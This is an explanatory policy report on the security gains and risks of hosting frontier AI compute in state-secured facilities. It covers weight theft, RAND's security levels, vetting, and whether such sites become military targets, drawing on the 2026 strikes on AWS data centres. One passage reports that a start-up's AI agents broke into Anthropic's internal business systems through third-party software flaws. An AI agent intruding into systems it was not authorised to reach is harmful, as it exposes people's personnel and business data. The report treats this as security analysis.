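# Risks of concentrating frontier AI compute in state-secured facilities

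## What state-secured frontier compute is and who proposes it

Frontier compute is the specialised chips, with their supporting buildings and power, that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Most of it is in commercial data centres, where companies provide their own guards and set their own security rules. Some people propose moving it, or the most sensitive part of it, into state-secured facilities, where a government controls physical entry, guards and security rules regardless of who owns the chips. Placing compute in such a facility is called state hosting. Supporters mainly want to prevent theft. A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model without the expense of making it. The proposals mostly concern the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, and supporters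 see rival states, especially China, as the likely thieves.

### Training, inference and experiments

Training produces the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the chips gradually adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the chips shift the weights towards whatever scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, released data that bear on how much this later stage adds. The successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining result but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude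 training with OpenAI's* (2026). Securing only the pretraining site would therefore leave part of what makes a model worth stealing unprotected.

Inference is running a trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Any group of chips that does this has to hold a full copy of the weights, so a company that serves customers from twenty data centres has twenty places from which somebody could steal the model.

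Research experiments are the smaller training runs and tests that staff use to find out what works before they commit to a large run. The resulting models often have little value in themselves, but a rival who knows the methods can train a strong model without stealing any weights.

Companies have published little about how they divide their chips among these uses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed that every developer log its chip-hours under headings such as research, inference for customers, inference for its own staff, and monitoring. In their made-up example of an unrestrained company, research on new capabilities takes 66% of chip-hours. Real figures are only starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measures the company now reports about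 itself.

What a secure site would have to hold depends on what its planners want to protect from theft. To protect the weights of an unreleased model, it would need to hold the training cluster and enough additional chips for staff to test and use the model. If the public also uses the model, the clusters that serve it would have to be inside too, because each one holds a copy of the weights. Customers could still send queries over the network, but the site would then hold a large part of the company's chips. Keeping the company's methods secret would require moving its experiments and researchers inside as well.

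### How large the site would have to be

Kaplan stated in the December article that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. (An operation is one addition or multiplication.) Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick for AI computing, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic usual for training, and a real run gets perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 25,000 H100s complete 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, a little under four months. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so the cluster needs about 35 megawatts, a modest data centre by the standards of 2026.

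The figure covers "most" models, and the largest may well lie above it. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, guessed at 25,000 H100s' worth of compute for one of Anthropic's mid-range Opus models, but thought that Fable 5.0, a more capable model, might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on Twitter that backslashN cites, but it excludes the experiments before training and the inference after it, which a developer also has to run.

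Most of the chips go to that other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of some 16 million in operation worldwide. A cluster of 25,000 is well under one per cent of what the three companies had. But single sites are growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the record for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

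A government could probably guard the training of a frontier model in one mid-sized building, but guarding every copy of the weights would mean securing much of an industry. Kaplan's figure is also a problem for supporters of state hosting, because if 25,000 chips are enough, many organisations have the chips and lack only the methods. backslashN called the figure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov was less sure, because the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities take, and the strongest models may still need more than most actors can hide. Either way, guarding one building does less to keep others from gaining a capability when that capability takes little compute to reproduce.

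### Guarding, owning, directing and permitting only one

People who argue about "government AI projects" often mean different things by the phrase. A state can guard the site, deciding who enters and what security rules apply, which is all that "state hosting" strictly means. It can own the chips. It can direct the work by choosing which models the staff train and for what purpose. It can also permit only one project, so that a single organisation in the country or alliance trains frontier models; this is a centralised project. None of these requires any of the others. An army can guard a company's chips, a ministry can keep its own chips in a rented commercial hall, and a government can direct work through a contract without owning anything.

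Several arrangements that exist or are on the drawing board show how far apart the four can come.

The loosest arrangement is a private data centre on leased federal land. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a campus at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government once enriched uranium. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives a private investment of more than $100 billion, completion in 2031 and a capacity of 1.8 gigawatts, enough to power about fifty clusters of the size worked out above. The department had announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, in March, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). It also picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina,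 which once produced plutonium and tritium for weapons, for a data centre with 2 gigawatts of generation on the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reported that by August the department was no longer accepting the private proposals it had sought for Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In these projects the government acts as a landlord. The Paducah announcement covers land, power and jobs but doesn't mention federal guards or security rules for the chips, so being on federal land is not enough to make a facility state-secured.

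Data centres on military bases come closer to being state-secured, since a base already has a perimeter and armed guards. In March 2026 the Army entered exclusive talks with the investment firm Carlyle over 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and with the data centre company CyrusOne over 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The developers pay for everything, about $2 billion at each site, and the Army receives computing capacity in exchange for the land. *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"), by 李, reports these details, partly from the Financial Times, and gives the planned opening dates as fiscal year 2027 for Fort Bliss and 2029 for Dugway. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that in November the Army invited proposals for 25-year leases at nine bases, due by January 18, 2027. The Army would not own the chips or the models, and how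 much protection it would give the tenants depends on the leases and on whether the leased land is inside the base's fence.

Under a decades-old arrangement at national laboratories such as Los Alamos, the federal government owns the site and the main computers, sets the security rules and decides the programme of work, while a contractor employs the staff. The arrangement serves government research and leaves private companies free to train whatever models they like elsewhere.

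A full national project would combine all four. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in the 1940s. No government had publicly set up such an AI project by late 2026.

### The proposals

The best-known forecast of such a project is "Situational Awareness", an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to overtake human researchers within a few years and thought the leading companies' security was far too weak to keep model weights and methods from Chinese intelligence. He therefore predicted that by about 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running an AI project in some form, and that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The government would not have to own the companies, and Aschenbrenner compared the likely relationship to the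 Pentagon's with its large contractors. The essays are partly forecast and partly advocacy, and their argument depends heavily on the short timetable, since a slower one would give private companies time to improve their security.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a related idea first among its recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The programme would use long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and give priority in the supply of materials. The government's role would mainly be to direct the work with public money. The recommendation did not require the state to own the chips or companies to move them into state-secured facilities.

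Other writers doubted the comparison. In 2024 researchers in AI governance introduced the term "soft nationalization" for a process in which the US government gradually adds controls, such as closer oversight, security requirements, staff vetting, limits on customers, and possibly a shareholding. They expected outright ownership only as a last resort, because several of the companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each, their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business, and the government could get the control it wanted over military and cyber uses without buying anything. One critic replied that these obstacles would stop a government that sees AI as a normal industry, but not one seriously afraid of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The two sides disagree mainly about how alarmed officials will become, and how fast. State hosting is consistent with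 soft nationalization, since it gives the government control over where the compute is located and who can enter the facility without changing who owns it.

By 2026 newspaper columnists were debating nationalization itself. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that it "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". In May, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett had argued for nationalizing parts of the industry. Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?* that the state does better as a referee than as the main player. Adam Thierer went further in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposing government control as well as ownership and arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of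 safety or security. The dispute does not follow party lines neatly. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick mocked Republicans for favouring federal stakes in private companies after calling Democrats socialists.

Much of this debate is about who should own the companies and profit from them, which is a separate question from where the chips are located. A nationalized company could keep using commercial data centres, and a private company could train its models on an army base.

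### The claimed gain, the risks and the comparison case

Supporters say state hosting would better protect model weights and methods against the most capable foreign intelligence services. Critics name five risks. State hosting might make the compute a military target in war, and a target for sabotage in peacetime by a rival trying to stop another country from gaining a decisive lead. It might create a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops the whole system. Access to models might come to depend on political favour. The executive might gain power over AI at the expense of legislatures and courts. Outside oversight might weaken, since independent evaluators, journalists and whistleblowers find it harder to see into a guarded site.

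Each of these should be judged against a comparison case in which the same models and chips sit in private facilities that must meet government security rules, rather than against the loosely guarded private data centres of a few years ago. Much of the criticism of state hosting also applies to the comparison case. The data centres attacked in the Gulf in 2026 were commercial, and the 2026 federal framework for releasing models covers companies that run their own sites. A risk counts against state hosting only to the extent that moving the chips into a state-secured facility makes it worse. The claimed gain should be judged the same way, because a government can also require a private operator to reach a given level on the scale for protecting weights drawn up by RAND, an American research institute.

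## The security gains claimed for state hosting

### The argument for a state site

The case for state hosting starts from the threat of foreign intelligence services stealing the weights of frontier models. The best of these services can get past any defence a company can build alone. A government has vetting records, intelligence agencies, police powers and armed forces that companies lack, and it can use them most freely on land it controls. Supporters conclude that the weights should be kept on such land.

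The motive for state hosting, preventing the theft of models, is the easiest part of the case to defend. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on AI security, pointed out in the talk *Security* that a thief can strip out a model's safety training as well as use the model for free. Theft becomes more valuable if models begin to do AI research themselves, because the thief would gain the equivalent of a research staff. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, take as their main case a laboratory close to automating its research, where the model is worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product.

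There is no public evidence that a foreign government has taken a frontier model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the source of the scale that supporters usually cite, identifies only one certain leak of a leading model and arguably a second. The models were from Meta and Mistral, and spies were not responsible for either leak. But the lack of public evidence proves little, because RAND's interviewees from national security agencies said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

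A company defending itself alone would have far fewer resources than a state-backed attacker. Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, aided by access that a state has built up over decades. Companies also have a weak incentive to pay for defences against such an attacker. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that the top level of security could take five years of research and a massive investment, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company.

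That leaves the claim that a government's advantages depend on its owning the ground, which supporters often assume and seldom argue for.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessed passwords to armed break-ins. The experts scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. RAND defined one security level for each class, and generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it stops. Each level also includes the defences from the levels below it.

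| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, weights kept on servers only |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme |
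| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that keep the weights encrypted in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The claim of protection is weakest at SL5, the highest level. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level covers, whereas at SL5 one could only "plausibly" claim that it does. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

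Government help can include secret intelligence about attackers, background checks and expert testing as well as buildings. The experts disagreed most about the security levels where that help would matter. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system would ever seriously slow down a top-priority state operation, in which case a state site would fail too. RAND's requirement of two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5 looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement.

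### How close the laboratories are

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun parts of SL4, and that some were far behind. This was a personal estimate, since the companies don't publish their levels. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, from the same year, was meant to stop most attackers but expressly excluded state programmes that target the company.

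Planning has since moved faster than construction. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, published its first draft standard in March 2026, and its acknowledgements include security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chip designs. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's own AI testing centre, so detailed rules were still being written even for the middle of the scale.

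The government was also late. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centre standards for military and intelligence use, but the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* found in June 2026 that nobody had produced them. Models kept improving in the meantime, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies' security has fallen behind the models they use only internally, which are often their strongest.

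### Which measures need a state site

Under the US National Industrial Security Program, roughly 10,000 companies handle classified information in their own buildings, including companies that build satellites and missiles. The government investigates their employees and approves and inspects their secure rooms. An AI company could in principle have any security measure that these contractors have on their own premises, so such measures are not a reason to move its chips to a state-secured facility.

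Private companies are weakest at vetting staff. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff, with interviews of the employee and of referees for the top two. Only people in the highest grade could enter the secure zone unescorted, and always in pairs. Everyone would fill in a private version of the government's long background questionnaire. But a company can check the answers only against records it may lawfully see, which exclude intelligence files, and they concede that SL5 may need government vetting through classified contracts, shared information or new legislation. Employees of cleared contractors get government vetting without working on a government site, so it doesn't require state hosting.

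Moving to a base could make the staffing problem worse. Foreign citizens can't ordinarily hold a US clearance, and Thiergart said the laboratories employ an extremely high proportion of them, some of them irreplaceable. Thiergart also judged the clearance process too slow for the industry and thought it would be extremely hard to persuade engineers to move to the desert. A government could create a quicker check that is open to foreigners, but it could apply that check as easily in San Francisco as on an army base. American Security Project found no federal requirement for background checks on people with access to AI data centres.

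Counter-intelligence means finding the spies who get through. A company can watch its own networks and offices, but it can't intercept a foreign service's messages, and federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. The government can do both, and can legally polygraph employees of certain defence and intelligence contractors. The FBI also investigates and makes arrests on private premises. Counter-intelligence depends most on getting secret warnings to people cleared to receive them, and the contractor programme already provides for this.

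Armed guards are common at important private sites. Companies own most American nuclear power stations and employ armed guards under federal rules, and federal inspectors test those guards with mock attacks. Soldiers would bring heavier weapons, reinforcements and wider authority to use force, which would help against a team of commandos but hardly at all against someone who steals a password. State guarding also fails at times. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its enriched uranium.

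Control of the airspace comes closest to requiring a state site. The aviation authority can ban flights over private property, as it has long done over Disney's theme parks, but a ban doesn't stop a drone whose pilot ignores it. A company may detect the drone, but federal law allows only public authorities to jam it or shoot it down, and the armed forces' power to do so is clearest over their own installations. Congress could station federal teams at private data centres, but a military base already has the authority. The gain is small against theft, since a drone can at most help a thief by photographing the site or carrying a radio receiver to the roof, but it is larger against physical attack.

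Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that working electronics give off, from which a skilled listener can sometimes reconstruct data. Thiergart and colleagues want the secure zone to follow the construction rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling, no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. The racks that hold the weights would have their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Shielding works equally well on private and government land, and defence contractors already build rooms to the same construction rules. A company would need some official help with testing, because parts of the US emission standards are secret.

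Network isolation is probably the most effective protection against theft, and it depends on how the network is designed. The draft standard puts the weights in small enclaves inside an outer network that has no connection to the outside world. A physical limit on the data rate out of each enclave makes copying slow. If the weights take up two terabytes and the link carries one megabit a second, a thief would need about six months to copy them out, yet the same link can carry about 20,000 words of model output every second. The outer network may extend to offices in other cities through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so researchers need not live near the chips. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such long links can withstand a top state attacker.

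Private companies already run isolated systems for government secrets. The *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from Impact Level 6, a Pentagon standard for commercial cloud providers that handle information classified as secret. SL5 requires more than Impact Level 6, and nobody has shown it working at the scale of a frontier cluster, which would be just as difficult on a military base.

Inspecting the supply chain is harder for both state and private sites. The American Security Project lists printed circuit boards, optical parts and cooling equipment that American technology companies buy from China, and a state site would probably buy from many of the same factories. The SL5 draft would have companies examine a sample of AI chips for tampering and check that their security features work. Some of those features don't exist yet. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate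 processor, and the security guarantees for commercial chips don't cover attackers with physical access to the hardware. Buyers have to request changes years before a chip goes into production. A government could help by sharing what it knows about suppliers and by using its buying power to support those requests, and it could do both for a private site.

### Breaches of companies and governments

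Two incidents in October 2026 gave supporters of state hosting new examples to cite. In one, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television on September 30. The FBI says that a camera the company then installed filmed an OpenAI engineer coming in to check behind the television. According to the complaint, the engineer had also asked a software tool about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. Agents arrested the engineer on October 9. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights or source code.

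The security start-up Cathedral reported later in the month that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, personnel and IT systems among them. The agents entered through flaws in other companies' software and reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, according to the Peruvian outlet Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which relays the Washington Post. Anthropic said that the weights, source code and customers' conversations were safe, that its monitoring had caught part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications.

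Neither incident is known to have exposed any weights. A guarded data centre would not have prevented either one, because the recorder was in an office and the messages were in ordinary business software. Both incidents put conversations about how the models work at risk. A later RAND report explains that weights can be kept in one secure place, but the techniques behind them are harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a Google engineer for copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. A state site would also have to cover researchers and their daily correspondence to prevent this kind of loss.

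Guarding the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos did little to stop spies who were authorized to be there. The site was remote, with army guards and censored mail, yet at least three people who worked there, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

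More recent losses involved digital files, so they are closer to the theft of model weights. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Other attackers built one of them into WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries by RAND's count, and into NotPetya, which did more than $10 billion of damage. In 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools, and a jury later convicted a former CIA programmer of supplying them. The CIA's own review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the unit had no effective control over removable drives. Both agencies were among the most security-minded organisations in the world, and the CIA still lost large files from a closed network to an insider.

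Vetting AI researchers through the US government's clearance system would expose their personal records to any future breach of that system. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, whom US officials linked to China, had taken background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people, including the questionnaires that applicants for clearances fill in. A foreign intelligence service with those forms can learn who is in debt and who has relatives abroad.

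In July 2025 attackers used a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into organisations around the world, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups. The agency's parent, the Energy Department, said that the attack had affected very few systems, and there was no sign that classified information had been lost. The department partly credited its wide use of Microsoft's commercial cloud, which didn't have the flaw.

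The record rules out the simple version of the argument, in which a state site puts the weights beyond the reach of a determined state or a disloyal employee. It does not show that governments are worse at keeping secrets than AI companies, because governments hold far more secrets and draw the best attackers, and no one can count the secrets they have kept. Attackers breached the nuclear agency's office software in 2025 but appear not to have breached its classified networks. Anthropic's weights similarly appear to have stayed secure in 2026.

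### One project or several

Some supporters want to go further than guarded sites and merge the laboratories into one project, because they think one is easier to defend than many. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money than any one of the laboratories it replaced, and closer access to the government's best security. But merging the laboratories would show rivals that the project matters, so attacks may be stronger and may start before the defences are ready. A larger project would also have more people and buildings to secure, which would offset some of the benefit of merging.

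Whether merging projects reduces the risk of theft depends on how much harder attackers would try to rob the merged project. Suppose that three projects have equally good models and that a foreign intelligence service has an independent 10% chance of stealing each one's weights. The chance that at least one project loses its weights is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Merging the three lowers the chance to 10% if the service tries no harder than before. If the merger leads it to try hard enough to raise its chance of success to 27%, the gain disappears. Nobody has the data to estimate how the service would react.

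One reader of the essay replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more projects also mean more people who might leak secrets or spy. Uneven defences do increase the total risk. If two of the three projects cut their risk to 5% but a careless third has a 30% risk, the total is about 37%, higher than with three equally mediocre projects. Cutting the third project's risk to 5% as well lowers the total to about 14%. This supports a compulsory minimum standard, which a government can impose on separate companies. The weakest project's security also matters only if its model is worth stealing, and a theft from a laboratory a year behind the leader gives away much less.

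Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, or require them to secure themselves, though they note that they aren't security experts. They find the overall effect of merging the projects on theft unclear, and tentatively oppose a merger because it would concentrate power. They think a merger would probably protect weights from weaker thieves more reliably than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to keep trying. State hosting doesn't by itself determine whether projects merge, since three rival companies could each rent a hall on the same base or on three different ones.

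### How much hosting itself adds

RAND lists seventeen measures for SL5 beyond those of the lower levels, most of them concerning hardware, software and access rules. Soldiers or police would clearly improve two, the heavier guarding of the site and the personal protection of key staff, which also applies at their homes. Another, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, requires government approval, which contractors obtain for their own buildings. This count doesn't show how much each measure matters, but it suggests that a company that moved its chips onto a base and changed nothing else would stay at about the same security level.

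The better argument for state hosting is that a base commander has less reason than a company racing its competitors to make exceptions to security rules. At SL5, security must come before keeping the system running, so staff may not, for instance, plug in an outside device to fix an urgent fault. Private sites could have a similar safeguard if the law placed resident inspectors there, as at nuclear power stations, and gave them the power to shut a cluster down. The United States has no such law for AI. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, describes draft NIST guidance that divides responsibility among data centre operators, their tenants and the owners of the models. Such guidance binds companies only if a contract or another rule adopts it.

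The security gain from state hosting depends on how secure the private alternative would be. Compared with private sites that have government vetting, regular inspections and rules close to SL5, state hosting adds control of the airspace, stronger guards and a commander who doesn't answer to shareholders. Together these improve protection against theft modestly. State hosting adds more if Congress never passes such rules, because the Army can write security terms into a lease without waiting for a new law. The gain is largest for an unreleased model, because once the company serves the model to the public from commercial data centres, guarding the training site protects only one of many copies.

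## Whether state hosting makes compute a lawful target in war

Supporters of state hosting want guards and fences to prevent theft, but a site that looks like part of a country's armed forces may attract attacks. Critics who fear this rely on three premises. The first is that the law of war permits attacks on military objectives but forbids attacks on civilian objects. The second is that moving frontier compute into a state-secured facility makes it a military objective. The third is that the same compute would have remained civilian in private hands. If all three premises hold, state hosting gives an enemy the legal right to destroy chips that it would otherwise have had to spare.

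The argument covers only armed conflict, since different rules govern peacetime sabotage to slow a rival. It also assumes that the law affects what armies do. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 provides the first real evidence of whether that is true for data centres.

### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the treaty, but according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a Just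 Security legal analysis, the definition binds them as customary law. China, the rival that most worries supporters of state hosting, is a party.

"Nature" covers things that are military in themselves, such as tanks and barracks. "Location" covers places that matter because of where they are, such as a mountain pass an army needs to cross. "Use" means what the object does now, and "purpose" means what its owners intend to do with it later, so an empty school can qualify as a military objective once an army has decided to house troops there. For data centres, Just Security treats use and purpose as the deciding criteria. The definition does not mention ownership or guards, so a health ministry's computer centre is civilian although the state owns it, and a missile factory is a military objective even if a private company owns it.

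A contract with an army does not by itself make a data centre a lawful target. If it did, every data centre that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle own in the world would be a target, because the four companies share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. A data centre's legal status depends on what that particular building does. One that processes military intelligence or runs military AI contributes effectively to military action, but in Just Security's example, one that merely stores personnel files on the park rangers of the US Army Corps of Engineers does not, even though the Army is the customer. Once a company has finished training a model and an army runs it elsewhere, the training site is not a target merely because the model came from there.

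Lawyers disagree about how closely an object must be linked to the fighting to be a lawful target. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, the object's contribution need not be direct or proximate, while a study group of the International Law Association called for a "proximate nexus". The United States also counts objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, which was its reason for bombing Islamic State's oil tankers in 2015. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many other states reject this broad reading. An enemy that adopted it could argue that a large AI company is a lawful target because of what it adds to the American economy.

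The second condition requires an advantage that is more than hypothetical, though it need not be immediate. Keeping copies of the data elsewhere does not give a building legal protection. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, holds that an attacker must assess the advantage independently of any backups. Just Security agrees that hitting one of several copies gives a definite advantage, but a smaller one, which justifies less harm to civilians. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt about what an object does must treat it as civilian.

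### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the first strike came at about 16:30 local time on March 1, when what Amazon first called "objects" hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, puts the strike before sunrise, perhaps because Amazon's log gave the time as 4:30 a.m. Pacific. The fire department cut the power to the building and its generators. By the next day a second group of Amazon buildings in the UAE had lost power and one in Bahrain had gone offline. Late on March 2 Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed close enough to damage a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures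 and the power supply, and in some places water from the firefighting also damaged equipment.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate groups of buildings that can take over from one another if one fails. The UAE region has three. Two of them (mec1-az2 and mec1-az3) failed within a day of each other. The third (mec1-az1) kept running, but some of its services depended on the damaged zones and were disrupted too. The usual practice of spreading systems across zones wasn't enough to protect customers. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) lists three large UAE banks, two payment companies, the data company Snowflake and the ride-hailing service Careem among those that reported outages.

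Later in March, Amazon confirmed that drones had caused a second disruption in Bahrain, according to eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon's Middle East Cloud Operations*. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center* (2026) reported that Iranian missiles hit the Bahraini headquarters of the telecoms company Batelco, which housed AWS equipment, on April 1, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on April 2. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole AWS region offline.

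The buildings stayed out of service far longer than most of the businesses that relied on them. Tom's Hardware reported that about two months into the outage, Amazon had stopped billing customers in the UAE region and expected repairs to take several more months. On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, Amazon gave up on recovering anything stored only in Bahrain or only in mec1-az2, so customers without copies elsewhere lost that data permanently. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next Bahrain update for early 2027, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

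### Iran's reasons and the missing facts

Iran's Fars News Agency wrote that the Bahrain facility was deliberately targeted "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that this reverses the order the law requires, because an attacker must establish what a building does before striking it. The Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iranian state media cited American use of AI systems hosted on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

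Iran's general claim has some basis. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Claude for certain intelligence functions. But there is no public evidence that any of this work ran in the buildings Iran hit. US rules require contracted cloud companies to keep military data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises an exception, so the most sensitive data was probably not there. The buildings could still have been running AI systems without storing much data, because commanders want computing power close to the fighting to reduce delay. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is unclear whether the drone that landed near the Bahrain facility was aimed at it. DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found signs that UAE authorities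 had repeatedly played down the damage from Iranian drones, which makes the strikes harder to assess.

Iran probably did not know what was in the buildings either. RUSI judges that Iran expected the strikes to have little military effect and was more likely trying to scare off investors, warn companies that help the US military, and disrupt daily life in the Gulf. If the centres did no military work and weren't about to, the strikes were unlawful. Moffet and Travers call them likely war crimes in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, but Just Security thinks too few facts are public to judge.

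Iran later threatened a frontier AI site directly. In early April the Revolutionary Guards released a video promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE, the campus under construction for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, if the United States struck Iran's power plants (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Because the threat depended on US action elsewhere, a promise by OpenAI to keep military work off the site would not have met Iran's condition.

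### The reported strikes in Tehran

Iran was accused of bombing data centres, and Moffet and Travers write that US and Israeli forces also bombed at least two in Tehran on March 5. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites civil society reports that one of the two had links to the Revolutionary Guards. Little else is public about these strikes, and neither account identifies the buildings.

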